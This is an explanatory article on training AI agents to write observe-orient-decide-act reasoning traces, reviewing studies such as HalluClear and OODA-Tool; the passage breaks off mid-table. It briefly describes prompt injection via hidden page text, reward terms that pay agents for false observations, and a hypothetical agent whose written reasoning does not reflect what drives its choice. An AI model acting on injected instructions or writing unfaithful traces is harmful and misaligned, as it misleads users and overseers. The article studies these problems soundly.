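# Observe, orient, decide, act: structured reasoning traces and the reliability of AI agents

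## Boyd's decision loop and the reasoning traces of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as mouse clicks or calls to a search tool, and reading the results. Before acting, many agents write out some text about what to do, called a reasoning trace. Developers can leave the trace's form open or impose one. Several groups have tried a form from military theory, the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd used to describe decision-making in combat. An agent that follows it writes a short passage for each of the four stages before it acts.

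Developers who impose such stages usually hope that an agent will make fewer mistakes and invent less if it has to write down what it sees before it decides. They also hope that a person who reads the stages afterwards can learn why the agent acted as it did. Evidence for one of these benefits is not necessarily evidence for the other. Few experiments test agents trained on the OODA format itself, so much of the relevant evidence comes from studies of written reasoning in general.

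### Boyd's loop

Boyd retired from the US Air Force as a colonel in 1975 and spent much of the next two decades on a set of briefings about conflict. He revised them constantly and never turned them into a book. Air University Press published them as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), with an introduction and an appendix on the loop by his biographer Grant Hammond.

The loop begins with observation, in which a person takes in their surroundings and their own place in them. Boyd first called this stage "sensing", but people found the acronym SODA comical. During orientation, the person interprets the new information in light of inherited dispositions, cultural tradition and previous experience, taking their picture of the situation apart and putting it together again. They choose a course of action in the decision stage and carry it out in the action stage. In his last sketch of the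 loop, from June 1995, Boyd labelled decision "hypothesis" and action "test". A pilot who turns to meet an opponent's expected move is testing a guess, and the opponent's actual move becomes a new observation.

The arrows in that sketch run forward from each stage to the next, and back to observation from decision and action. Two more, which Boyd marked "implicit guidance and control", start at orientation. One goes back to observation, because what people already believe affects what they look for. The other skips decision and goes straight to action, as when a trained pilot reacts to a familiar shape without stopping to choose. Leslie Blaha, in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, a NATO paper, adds that action feeds back directly only to observation. The result of an act can therefore influence the next decision only after passing through orientation.

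Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, or focal point, and "the most important part of the OODA loop", because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Each pass through the loop also shapes later orientation.

Many of Boyd's readers object to using the loop as a procedure. In *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, an essay on the site Contraptions, Venkatesh Rao compares it to Freud's id, ego and superego, as an attempt to describe cognition that people then mistook for instructions. Rao mocks readers who treat the stages as a clock, with the mind in one box at a time ("It is Orient o'clock"). In Rao's reading, all four stages run in parallel at varying intensities, but orientation is somewhat separate and interrupts or corrects the other three. Rao also warns against looking for the parts of the brain that observe or decide, because the diagram describes roles, and the same part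 can play different roles at different times.

Others reach a similar view. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, on the blog Slightly East of New, contrasts plan-do-check-act, a method teams use to improve a process, with Boyd's loop, which represents how a living system deals with its surroundings. *Boyd's OODA Loop*, a paper for people who lead teams in conflict, treats the simple sequential circle as a popular misconception, and Hammond notes that Boyd never drew the familiar ring of four arrows. Blaha classes the loop as a descriptive model and reports that critics found it too vague to implement. Some of these critics built more explicit versions. In 2004, Rousseau and Breton gave each stage its own modules so that programmers could build agents around them.

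Boyd's slides also contain some support for the objectors. A table of harmful interactions in an organisation includes "fixed recipe", which Boyd glossed as being cut off from the environment but connected to "some formality". Another slide urges commanders to favour the implicit over the explicit. A format that requires an agent to spell out every stage every time fits poorly with both. But Boyd had in mind people whose shared experience lets them leave things unsaid, and whether a language model benefits from spelling things out has to be tested by experiment. The sequential version also has more basis in Boyd's own work than its critics tend to acknowledge. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, also on Slightly East of New, Boyd was still describing a linear order of stages in 1989. A trace with four headings matches that earlier account much more closely than it matches the 1995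 sketch.

### How a language-model agent runs

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier on the blog Schneier on Security, adopts the AI company Anthropic's definition: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". The loop is ordinary software. It gives the model a history that contains the task and everything that has happened so far. The model writes a reasoning trace and then an action. The software executes the action, appends the result (such as a new screenshot or a page of search results) to the history, and calls the model again, until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out. The full sequence of observations, traces and actions is the agent's trajectory.

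Write *h* for the history, *z* for the trace and *a* for the action. The probability that the model produces a given trace and action is then

p(z, a | h) = p(z | h) × p(a | h, z).

The second factor, p(a | h, z), shows how a trace can affect the action. The model generates its action a few characters at a time, and its input contains everything it has already written, including the trace, so a different trace can lead to a different action. But the factor also includes the history *h*, and the model can base its action on that alone. In that case, p(a | h, z) has the same value whatever the trace contains.

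Any agent of this kind already observes and acts in Boyd's sense, because the software delivers results and executes commands. An OODA trace adds structure inside *z*. Its observe passage restates part of the history and can introduce errors. Its act passage only describes an action that the software has yet to carry out.

In an invented example, an agent has to buy the cheaper of two kettles, delivery included. The page lists kettle A at $24 plus $6 for delivery, and kettle B at $27 with free delivery.

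| Format | Text the agent writes before it clicks |
|---|---|
| Free-form trace | A looks cheaper, but delivery brings it to $30. B is $27 all in, so I'll buy B. |
| OODA trace | **Observe:** A costs $24 plus $6 delivery; B costs $27 with free delivery. **Orient:** The task counts delivery, so the totals to compare are $30 and $27. **Decide:** Buy B. **Act:** Click the "Buy" button next to B. |

Both traces contain the same comparison. The OODA version makes it harder to leave a step out, and it gives a developer fixed places to look for errors. But it is also longer, and an agent has to produce the extra text at every step of a task that may take fifty steps.

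### From free-form reasoning to prompted loops

The free-form pattern goes back to ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers had already found that language models answered many questions better after writing out intermediate steps, and others had used models to issue actions without written reasoning. ReAct combined these approaches by having the model write a thought, take an action, read the result and write the next thought. A few worked examples in the prompt were enough to show the model the format, and no rule specified what a thought had to contain. Most later agents use a variant of this loop.

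By 2024 developers were trying Boyd's stages as a prompt. In *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning*, Nguyen, Annunziata and colleagues (2024) tested an OODA loop built into OpenSSA, an open-source framework from Aitomatic, the company where most of them worked. They used FinanceBench, a public test set of questions about company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some questions require only a single figure, while others require a financial ratio and a judgement of whether it is healthy.

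Their baseline was a standard retrieval system. It used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that software can compare meanings, to fetch the ten passages closest to the question. GPT-3.5 then wrote an answer from them in a single pass. The researchers made three more systems by fine-tuning the answering model, the embedding model or both on 100 FinanceBench examples. A fifth system used both models without fine-tuning and added the OODA loop, in which it gathered data, assessed how the data fit the question, chose a next step, carried it out and repeated the process. That system could split a hard question into easier ones and go back to the filings for each.

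Human graders marked the answers to the 41 questions that the researchers had kept out of training.

| System | Easier questions | Harder questions | All 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, no fine-tuning | 55% | 16% | 37% |
| Single pass, both models fine-tuned | 77% | 37% | 59% |
| OODA loop, no fine-tuning | 91% | 79% | 85% |

The overall figures correspond to 15, 24 and 35 correct answers. One example suggests where the gain came from. When asked for Verizon's quick ratio, a measure of whether a firm can cover its short-term debts, the single-pass system replied that its passages lacked the necessary figures. The OODA system found the cash, receivables and current liabilities and calculated a ratio of 0.54.

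A jump from 37% to 85% is large even with so few questions, but it is hard to attribute to Boyd's loop, because the OODA system was the only one that could search more than once and the Verizon failure came from not finding figures. A plain loop with the instruction "search again until you have what you need" might have done as well, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test one. They recommend "OODA reasoning or other iterative reasoning mechanisms", which is about as much as their data support. They also did not train any model to write OODA traces. The result supports repeated retrieval with some structured prompting, on a model that is now several generations old.

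### Training an agent to write the stages

Training on OODA traces began in 2026 with HalluClear, which trains agents that operate software through its screen, and OODA-Tool, which trains agents that call tools. Both use standard methods to change the model's weights so that it produces the format by default and doesn't have to be prompted for it each time.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs, here traces with the four stages filled in and a correct action at the end. Developers adjust the model's weights to make each piece of the example text more probable given the text before it. Because training measures success by resemblance to the examples, a model can learn to write a convincing orient passage whether or not its action comes to depend on that passage.

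Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze each original weight matrix *W* and learn a small correction to it, called an adapter, which is the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The model then computes with *W + BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. LoRA determines only which numbers change, so developers can combine it with training by imitation or by reward.

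Training by reward is reinforcement learning (RL): the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, grades on a curve. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

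A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the agent attempts the kettle task four times. The scoring rule gives 0.8 for buying the right kettle and 0.2 for including all four OODA headings.

| Output | Kettle bought | Four headings? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (right) | yes | 1.0 | +1.21 |
| 2 | B (right) | no | 0.8 | +0.73 |
| 3 | A (wrong) | yes | 0.2 | −0.73 |
| 4 | A (wrong) | no | 0.0 | −1.21 |

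The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. Training makes outputs 1 and 2 more likely and outputs 3 and 4 less likely, within limits that keep each update small. If all four attempts had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to training.

In the basic method, the advantage applies to the whole output. Suppose output 1 chose kettle B using a wrong sum, because it listed A's delivery as $8 when the page shows $6. The purchase is still right and all the headings are present, so training reinforces the wrong sum along with the rest of the output. A developer who wants accurate observe passages has to write a reward that checks them.

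### Success, hallucination and faithfulness

The false sum also shows that a higher success rate does not necessarily mean less hallucination. Researchers measure success by checking which kettle the agent bought. They measure hallucination, which is output unsupported by what the model was given or could know, by comparing the agent's statements with the page. An agent that writes $8 for a $6 delivery and buys kettle B has succeeded and hallucinated in the same step. Another agent might copy every price correctly, forget to add the delivery charge, and buy the wrong kettle without hallucinating.

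In the OpenSSA study, Nguyen and colleagues used software to check whether the retrieved passages supported each answer. On the 41 test questions, fine-tuning both models raised accuracy from 37% to 59%, while the support score fell from 0.70 to 0.51. The fall disappeared when they scored all 141 usable questions, including the 100 from training, so it may not be a general effect of fine-tuning. They left the OODA system out of this comparison because it retrieved several times per question. The study therefore gives evidence that the loop produced more correct answers, but not on whether it reduced hallucination.

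An agent can also go wrong even when it reports its inputs accurately. Raghavan and Schneier point out that Boyd's pilots could mostly trust their instruments, whereas an agent on the web takes its observations from pages that anyone may have written. A dishonest seller can post a false price, or hide a sentence in the listing that the model mistakes for an instruction from its user, an attack known as prompt injection. Eliminating hallucination would not help, since the agent would read the page accurately and act on it. Their essay argues from how these systems are built and reports no experiment, but the argument applies to any trace format, because putting text under an "observe" heading does not authenticate it.

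Faithfulness here means the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the model's output. Nguyen and colleagues use "Faithfulness" differently, as the name of their support score, which compares an answer with documents. A faithful trace can be useless if it accurately describes a bad method, as when an agent ignores delivery charges and writes that it is ignoring them.

The reverse case, in which a trace improves an agent's choices but misrepresents how it makes them, is more troublesome. Suppose 100 shopping pages each show two kettles, and on 90 of them a "free delivery" badge happens to sit beside the cheaper one. An agent that writes no trace clicks on whichever kettle comes first and gets the cheaper one 50 times. After training on OODA traces, it gets the cheaper one 90 times. The trace causes this improvement because the observe passage copies out the badge just before the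 agent acts, and the model has learned to buy the kettle with the badge. The orient passage contains a comparison of prices, but it has no effect on the choice. Anyone who read these traces would conclude that the agent compares prices, and the 90% success rate would seem to confirm this. To find the error, a researcher would have to intervene, for instance by raising the price of the kettle with the badge to $35, changing nothing else on the page, and seeing whether the agent still buys it.

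## HalluClear: training screen-operating agents to write OODA traces

In *HalluClear*, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained three open models that work from screenshots to write an OODA trace before each action. The trained agents chose the right action more often and hallucinated less, but ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the fall in hallucination and the OODA format for roughly a third. Jin and colleagues did not alter a screen to see whether the action changed with it, as the kettle example would require, so their experiment tests reliability but not faithfulness.

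### Hallucination as a bad decision

A screenshot shows an agent only part of its situation. The agent can't see which cookies the browser has stored, for example, though these may change what the next click does. Jin and colleagues therefore compare an action with the best one available from the same information, which consists of the user's instruction, the current screenshot and the history of the task. An agent hallucinates if it prefers an action that is worse than the best one by more than a set tolerance. Write *i* for the information, *Q* for how well an action can be expected to turn out, and ε for the tolerance. Action *a* is then a hallucination when

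max Q(i, a′) − Q(i, a) > ε,

where *a′* ranges over all the actions the agent could take.

This definition reverses how both of the earlier kettle cases are classified. The agent that misread the delivery charge did not hallucinate, because it still made the best purchase available, but the agent that copied every price correctly and bought the wrong kettle did. Following the same principle, HalluClear instructs its judges to classify a false statement as "no fatal hallucination" if the agent later corrects it or if it is too mild to affect the decision. The hallucination rate is therefore close to a rate of bad decisions and does not count the false statements in the Observe passages.

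Nobody can calculate *Q* for a real phone, so people and judge models instead sort errors into eight types, four of perception and four of reasoning.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Perception: screen state | Typing into a field that the agent has not yet clicked |
| Perception: element existence | Clicking a "back" arrow in a corner that is empty |
| Perception: element attribute | Tapping a slider that needs dragging |
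| Perception: element relation | Picking the wrong cell in a calendar grid |
| Reasoning: instruction | Opening the settings after an instruction to click the first slide |
| Reasoning: context | Contradicting its own reasoning, or using an action that is not on the allowed list |
| Reasoning: logic | Deciding to go back a screen to find meeting details, when nothing links the two |
| Reasoning: factuality | Taking Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile, for Paris when checking the weather |

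The three models made different kinds of errors before training. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, made most of its perception errors in judging how elements on the screen relate to each other. UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialized for operating software, perceived screens better but often ignored the instruction for the current step. Jin and colleagues suggest that specialist training may have made it overconfident or caused it to forget some of what it had learned earlier.

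### One step of the loop

In HalluClear's worked example, an agent is looking for the best deal on an item across several shopping sites and has reached a listing. It is prompted to describe the screen's layout, state and key elements in detail, so in the Observe passage it records that the item costs $209.00 and is used. In the Orient passage, it compares this price with what it found earlier on AliExpress and concludes that the listing is the best deal. In the Decide passage, it plans to add the item to the cart.

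The last stage, which Jin and colleagues call Act++, has three parts. The agent first writes the command, a click at particular coordinates. It then writes a reflection, in which it checks its reasoning for errors, compares the reasoning with the command, and ends with a fixed phrase indicating success or failure. Finally, it writes a conclusion that summarises the step for later use.

The agent writes the reflection after the command, so the reflection can't change the click it checks. The published prompts require the agent to report a failed check, but not to choose another action. The conclusion could help with later steps in a live task. But in HalluClear's tests, the history at each step came from a recording of someone else's correct actions, so what the agent wrote at one step never reached the next. Neither the reflection nor the conclusion could influence the action being tested,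 so any contribution they made to the scores must have come through training.

### Training and reward

The training data came from three public collections. ShowUI supplied screenshots of websites and desktop programs, with elements to click. AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey supplied recorded phone tasks, some with an instruction for each step and some with only the overall goal. Jin and colleagues used 3,000 samples for SFT and 6,000 for RL. A larger model wrote the OODA traces that the agents learned to imitate.

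The SFT stage involved little training. Jin and colleagues froze each model's image encoder and trained low-rank adapters on the rest, going through the data once in batches of 16, which took fewer than 190 updates. Because the encoder didn't change, any improvement in reading screens during this stage had to come from better use of its output.

The RL stage uses GRPO, with a reward made of a format term and an action term. The format term rewards an output that contains the required stages. The action term compares the command with the recorded one:

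R(action) = T × (1 + w × D).

*T* is 1 if the action type is right and 0 otherwise. *D* is 1 if the details are right, meaning a click lands close enough to its target or typed text matches. The weight *w* is 1 for actions that need a location, such as clicks, and 0.5 for actions such as typing. Suppose the recorded action is a click on "Add to Cart".

| Agent's command | T | D | Action reward |
|---|---|---|---|
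| Click on "Add to Cart" | 1 | 1 | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 |
| Click somewhere else | 1 | 0 | 1 × (1 + 0) = 1 |
| Scroll down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these three outputs formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If all three had the right format, the format term would add the same amount to each reward and leave the advantages unchanged. The term can help train an agent to write the stages, but it stops affecting the advantages once the agent writes them reliably.

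Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, measured a more general version of this problem. When they trained a phone agent with standard GRPO, the share of outputs with an advantage within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%, as the outputs within more groups earned nearly identical rewards. Scoring outputs relative to their group also causes another problem for HalluClear's reward. If one output clicks in the wrong place and every other output in the group gets the type of action wrong, the misplaced click scores highest, and training makes it more likely.

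Neither term of the reward depends on whether the trace is true, so an agent is not penalized for writing a false price in its Observe passage as long as it clicks "Add to Cart". It could also decide on one action and carry out another without penalty, provided that the action it carried out was the recorded one. The reflection is supposed to catch such a mismatch, but the reward does not depend on whether it does.

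Hu and colleagues included a check of this kind, using fixed rules to score how well an agent's action matched the intention in its trace. They gave vague reasoning a neutral score so that it would earn no credit. On altered screens, where the evidence for the original action was missing or contradictory, the extra term raised success from 78.58% to 80.21%. On ordinary screens, success fell slightly, from 66.35% to 65.62%. The benefit was small, and an agent would still earn this kind of consistency reward for a false observation that led to a matching plan.

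### Accuracy and hallucination after training

Jin and colleagues trained and tested Qwen2.5-VL and two specialist models, UI-TARS-1.5 and GUI-Owl, each with about seven billion parameters. ScreenSpot-V2 tests whether an agent clicks the right element on phone, desktop and web screens, and ScreenSpot-Pro tests this in professional software at very high resolution. On AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, a step counts as successful only if both the type of action and its details match the recording. In the "step given" version, the agent receives an instruction for each step, and in the "goal only" version, it must work out each step itself.

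| Test (%) | Qwen2.5-VL | GUI-Owl | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 77.18 → 86.62 | 81.90 → 88.67 | 86.55 → 88.36 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 22.58 → 31.31 | 38.52 → 43.58 | 43.83 → 48.77 |
| AndroidControl, step given | 60.93 → 87.49 | 72.65 → 87.46 | 66.86 → 88.81 |
| AndroidControl, goal only | 47.22 → 66.72 | 57.23 → 68.19 | 53.96 → 69.44 |
| GUI-Odyssey, step given | 69.26 → 77.71 | 62.20 → 79.58 | 75.88 → 83.09 |
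| GUI-Odyssey, goal only | 47.63 → 53.99 | 49.00 → 58.82 | 63.22 → 63.34 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 57.54 → 24.98 | 54.46 → 21.28 | 41.27 → 21.73 |

Every figure improved, though UI-TARS barely improved on GUI-Odyssey when it was given only the goal. But comparing the trained models with the untrained ones exaggerates the effect of training, for two reasons.

One difference between the trained and untrained models was the prompt. Jin and colleagues gave each untrained model the prompt its developers recommend, which they considered fairest, and used their own OODA prompt for the trained agents. Scores can depend heavily on such choices. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported 89.0% on ScreenSpot-V2 for the same untrained Qwen model, higher than HalluClear's figure after training. It also reported an untrained score of 52.4% on GUI-Odyssey with the goal only. Measured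 from that score, HalluClear's gain on the test would shrink from 6.4 points to 1.6. This comparison is rough because the two groups may have scored some steps differently, but it suggests that some of the improvement came from a weak starting point.

The other reason is that two of the three training collections also supplied test data. Jin and colleagues kept the test portions separate, but an agent can still learn which of several valid actions a collection usually records. In one of their examples, the recorded action is the phone's back command, while the agent taps a back arrow in the app, which also works. They found similar cases in which an agent opened an app by tapping its icon, or clicked a search suggestion without typing out the query. Their hallucination judges are supposed to accept such alternatives, but the step score and the reward compare the agent's action with the recorded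 one. An agent that learns to use the back command instead of the arrow, as in the recording, will score higher without making better decisions.

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this problem partial verifiability, meaning that several actions may be right but only one can be confirmed from the data. It may explain part of UI-TARS's improvement on AndroidControl when the model was given an instruction for each step. The share of steps on which it chose the recorded type of action rose from 73.88% to 93.88%, although the instruction told it what to do in both cases.

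### How much the OODA format added

Neither problem should affect a comparison between two agents that had the same training data, one with OODA traces and one without. The appendix of HalluClear reports such comparisons for all three models. These are the hallucination rates:

| Version (hallucination rate, %) | Qwen2.5-VL | GUI-Owl | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.54 | 54.46 | 41.27 |
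| SFT | 39.17 | 34.01 | 35.80 |
| SFT and RL | 35.81 | 30.90 | 29.98 |
| SFT with OODA | 29.33 | 26.91 | 29.13 |
| SFT and RL with OODA | 24.98 | 21.28 | 21.73 |

For Qwen2.5-VL, the rate falls by 32.56 percentage points in total. SFT without OODA accounts for 18.37 of these points, and RL adds another 3.36. Adding OODA to SFT and RL lowers the rate from 35.81% to 24.98%, which accounts for the remaining 10.83 points, or a third of the total. By the same calculation, OODA accounts for 9.62 of 33.18 points for GUI-Owl (29%) and 8.25 of 19.54 for UI-TARS (42%).

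These shares depend somewhat on the order of subtraction. If OODA comes before RL, its contribution falls to 9.84, 7.10 and 6.67 points. The effect is sizeable either way. The full method removes between 28% and 31% of the hallucinations that remain after the same training without OODA.

Adding OODA to training with both SFT and RL also raised all six accuracy scores for all three models, by 0.24 to 12.40 points. Adding it to SFT alone again raised all 18 scores. Jin and colleagues report a single figure for each score, with no spread across repeated training runs, so a gain of 0.24 points means little. But 36 improvements out of 36 are hard to attribute to chance, even though many of the comparisons share a model.

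The largest gain was on ScreenSpot-Pro, where Qwen scored 22.58% before training.

| Qwen2.5-VL on ScreenSpot-Pro | Without OODA | With OODA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.29% | 18.28% |
| SFT and RL | 18.91% | 31.31% |

In the fuller results in HalluClear's appendix, OODA and RL helped here only when combined. Either one without the other left the model well below its starting point. These results don't support the main text's claim that RL reversed the damage done by SFT. Perhaps RL works only if the model writes a description of the screen, since RL can then favour descriptions that lead to accurate clicks. But it would be risky to build a theory on one model and one test, and the specialists did not show the same pattern. GUI-Owl scored above its starting point in all four trained versions, and UI-TARS gained from both OODA and RL.

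The gains from OODA were also larger when the agent received an instruction for each step. Averaged over the three models after SFT and RL, OODA added 7.5 points on AndroidControl with step instructions and 4.0 with the goal only. On GUI-Odyssey, it added 4.7 and 2.0 points. If the Orient passage helped mainly by making the agent work out what the situation called for, the gains should be larger with the goal only, because the agent then has more to work out. A simpler possibility is that the format makes the agent restate the instruction and look for the element named in it. This evidence is only suggestive, because with the goal alone, more of the agent's choices are reasonable but differ from the recorded action, and those are marked wrong however well the agent reasons.

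### Four stages, or just more reasoning?

We can't attribute these gains to Boyd's stages without knowing what the agents trained without OODA learned to write. Jin and colleagues call these agents' training "vanilla" SFT, but neither the ablation section nor the appendix on training describes the example outputs they were trained on. The appendix prints prompts for the untrained models and the OODA agents, but not for the agents trained without OODA.

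The hallucination figures would support quite different advice to a developer depending on what the vanilla examples contained. If the examples contained only actions, the experiment compares agents that reason in writing with agents that don't, and free-form reasoning might have done as well as the four stages. If they contained free-form traces by the same larger model, the experiment comes much closer to testing the format itself.

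The source of the traces matters too. An agent that imitates a larger model's description of a screen can learn what to look for, such as a price or a greyed-out button, but it could also learn this from a free-form description. If only the OODA agents had such descriptions to imitate, some of their advantage may have come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from the order of the stages.

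HalluClear also has no control for length. A trace that describes the layout, compares it with the history and states a plan is probably much longer than a one-line thought, and the extra text gives a model more computation before it chooses an action. A control would train an agent on free-form traces of the same length, written by the same larger model about the same screens. Testing a model without this training on the OODA prompt would also help show how much of the benefit a developer could get from prompting alone.

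Longer traces might hurt, since Yang and colleagues found that SFT on long reasoning often makes an agent's clicks less accurate. A trace contains far more text than the action that follows it, so a model can reduce its overall error by imitating the trace well and neglecting the coordinates. They addressed this by mixing in examples that go straight to the action and giving the action more weight.

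Jin and colleagues report the opposite pattern. SFT with OODA produced more accurate clicks than SFT without it for all three models on both ScreenSpot tests. If the OODA traces were longer, their content more than made up for any harm from their length. This result favours the traces, but it doesn't show that the four stages made them useful.

### The judge models

A fixed rule determines accuracy on recorded steps, but the hallucination rates depend on other models' judgement. To choose these judges, Jin and colleagues collected errors by open-source agents and labelled them by hand themselves. They then asked seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to classify each case as one of the eight types or as free of serious hallucination. A judge's credibility is the share of cases it classified correctly.

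| Judge | Credibility, exact type | Accuracy, hallucination or not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.814 | 89.8% |
| Seed-1.8 | 0.688 | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 0.600 | 76.0% |

The hallucination rate depends only on the yes-or-no judgement, so the right-hand column matters more here. Jin and colleagues deliberately included cases in which the agent's action differed from the recorded one but was still reasonable. A judge that only compared the two actions would get those cases wrong.

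They also revised their labels after seeing the judges' answers. When several judges disagreed with a label, the annotators read the judges' reasoning, and if they all found it sound, they added the judges' answer to the accepted labels. Jin and colleagues defend this as a conservative way to improve the labels, and it may well have improved them, but it also raises the judges' measured credibility. Seed-1.8's yes-or-no accuracy ranged from 84.0% on one annotator's cases to 62.4% on another's. Gemini's was about 90% on both, and the rates in the ablation come from Gemini.

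The judges then rated the agents on a second pool of queries, similar to ones that agents had got wrong, so Qwen's hallucination rate of 57.54% does not mean that it hallucinates on more than half of ordinary steps. Some of the remaining hallucinations may be false alarms. Gemini's precision, recall and accuracy on the labelled cases imply that it flagged about a fifth of the clean ones. Jin and colleagues had chosen many of those for their difficulty, so its false-alarm rate on the second pool was probably lower.

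The improvement was large under all three judges, but its size for GUI-Owl depended on the judge. The rate fell by 33.18 points under Gemini and by 15.98 under Seed-1.8. Most of this gap comes from the untrained model, which Gemini scored at 54.46% and Seed-1.8 at 39.02%. Their rates after training were similar. For Qwen2.5-VL, the three judges' estimates of the fall are within two points of each other.

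More worryingly, the judges may favour OODA traces for their form. A judge reads the trace along with the action, and when checking for instruction errors, it is prompted to focus on whether the reasoning shows a clear intent to follow the current step. An Orient passage is a natural place to show that intent, whereas the untrained Qwen and GUI-Owl models aren't prompted for written reasoning at all. An agent might therefore get a better verdict for the same click by explaining it more fully. The accuracy scores aren't subject to this bias, and they also rose when Jin and colleagues added OODA, so the bias can't explain the whole result, but it could have inflated the fall in hallucination.

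### Recorded steps and live tasks

All of HalluClear's tests score one action at a time on recorded screens. In real use, a wrong click leads to a different screen, and the agent has to notice and recover. Lu and colleagues checked how well scores on recorded steps predict success in AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a live Android system. Across the models they compared, scores on AndroidControl, with the agent given only the goal, accounted for 47% of the variation in live success, and scores on GUI-Odyssey accounted for 40%.

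Models with similar scores on AndroidControl can differ widely on live tasks in AndroidWorld. Given only the goal, AgentCPM-GUI-8B scored 69.2% on AndroidControl, and UI-TARS-7B, an earlier relative of HalluClear's UI-TARS model, scored 72.5%. In AndroidWorld, AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed 16.4% of the tasks and UI-TARS-7B completed 33.0%. HalluClear's trained agents scored between 66.7% and 69.4% on AndroidControl, so on this evidence they could perform quite well or quite poorly on live tasks.

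Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on recorded steps, much as HalluClear does in its RL stage, but without the OODA format. The model's AndroidControl score rose from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its AndroidWorld success rate rose only from 14.9% to 15.7%, and its score on a set of live web tasks fell from 28.8% to 19.8%. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the action history, because the agent trains with a history of correct actions but later has to work from a history of its own actions. Training on recordings can produce larger gains in AndroidWorld. Yang and colleagues raised an eight-billion-parameter agent's score there by 12.2 points with a different recipe, which included a limit on how far RL could move the model from its starting point.

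Developers could learn more about an OODA agent from a test that takes fewer resources than live tasks. Lu and colleagues devised one that uses recorded screens but keeps the agent's own outputs in the history. It stops when the agent's action no longer matches the recording. Its results accounted for 93% of the variation in AndroidWorld success. In this test, a HalluClear agent would read the summaries from its own conclusion passages at later steps, so an early misreading could affect what follows. That can't happen when each step starts from a correct history.

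The types of error may change as well. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) used a judge model to classify agents' failures on one set of recorded screenshots and two live benchmarks, WebForge and OSWorld. The most common failure on the recordings was misunderstanding the state of the screen. On WebForge it was clicking in the wrong place, and on OSWorld it was what the paper calls "hidden operation blindness". A format that reduces the errors common on recordings may do less to reduce those common elsewhere.

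Hu and colleagues' altered screens come closest to the intervention on the kettle page. The researchers covered parts of the screen, tampered with its content or changed the goal, so that the recorded action no longer made sense and the right response was to go back or stop. Untrained versions of HalluClear's three models had success rates of only 14.77% for Qwen2.5-VL, 12.11% for GUI-Owl and 26.88% for UI-TARS-1.5. Training on unaltered steps raised the success rate of Hu and colleagues' own eight-billion-parameter model only from 13.88% to 16.84%, while the same method with altered steps included raised it to 80.21%.

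HalluClear's agents also learned from ordinary recordings. If the price on a listing were covered up, an agent that relies on its Observe passage might report that the price is missing and go back. Another might write down a plausible price and click "Add to Cart", because that is what usually comes next on such a page. If the price were visible, both agents would write the same trace and earn the same score.

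## OODA-Tool: separate, checked stages for agents that call tools

*From State to Action* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes OODA-Tool, an agent whose stages have fixed fields, so that a program can compare them and block a tool call that conflicts with them. HalluClear's agents instead write all four stages as continuous text, and no program checks the stages against each other before the agent clicks.

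OODA-Tool took the right action more often than agents that call tools directly, but an older system that divides up the work without Boyd's stages achieved most of that gain. The study also comes closer than HalluClear to testing whether the written stages affect the action. In one version, the later stages had no access to the conversation and relied on what the Observe stage had written.

### State-action competition

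An agent that calls tools during a conversation has to keep track of what the user asked for, which details have changed since, and what earlier calls returned. The simplest design reads the whole conversation and writes the next call in a single step. Guo and colleagues argue that having to produce a call interferes with this tracking, so the agent responds sensibly to the latest message but drops a condition from an earlier one. They call this state-action competition. They expect ReAct agents to have the same problem, because a free-form thought has no fields for a program to check, and the model still learns to write the thought and the call as a single sequence.

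In one test case, a user wants details about a nearby attraction, and a search has returned two, each with three identifiers. The Historical Museum has the map identifier osm_id_001, the local identifier museum_001 and the Wikidata identifier Q123456. The user picks osm_id_001, but the tool that looks up details needs the Wikidata identifier. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, both the direct agent and the ReAct agent chose the right museum and the right tool but passed the tool museum_001, while OODA-Tool passed it Q123456.

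The wrong identifier came from the right row of the search results, so it would pass a check that only tested whether the value had appeared in the conversation. To catch the error, a program must distinguish between different kinds of identifiers.

### Four typed stages and a controller

Each of OODA-Tool's first three stages produces a typed state, an intermediate output with fixed fields that a program can check. The last stage produces the call or reply.

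| Stage | What the model writes | In the museum case |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The goal, known facts and their sources, current values, constraints, unfinished subgoals and recent changes | The user's choice is the Historical Museum, whose Wikidata identifier is Q123456 |
| Orient | A response mode, plus any missing values, violated constraints or unavailable tools | The agent has every value it needs |
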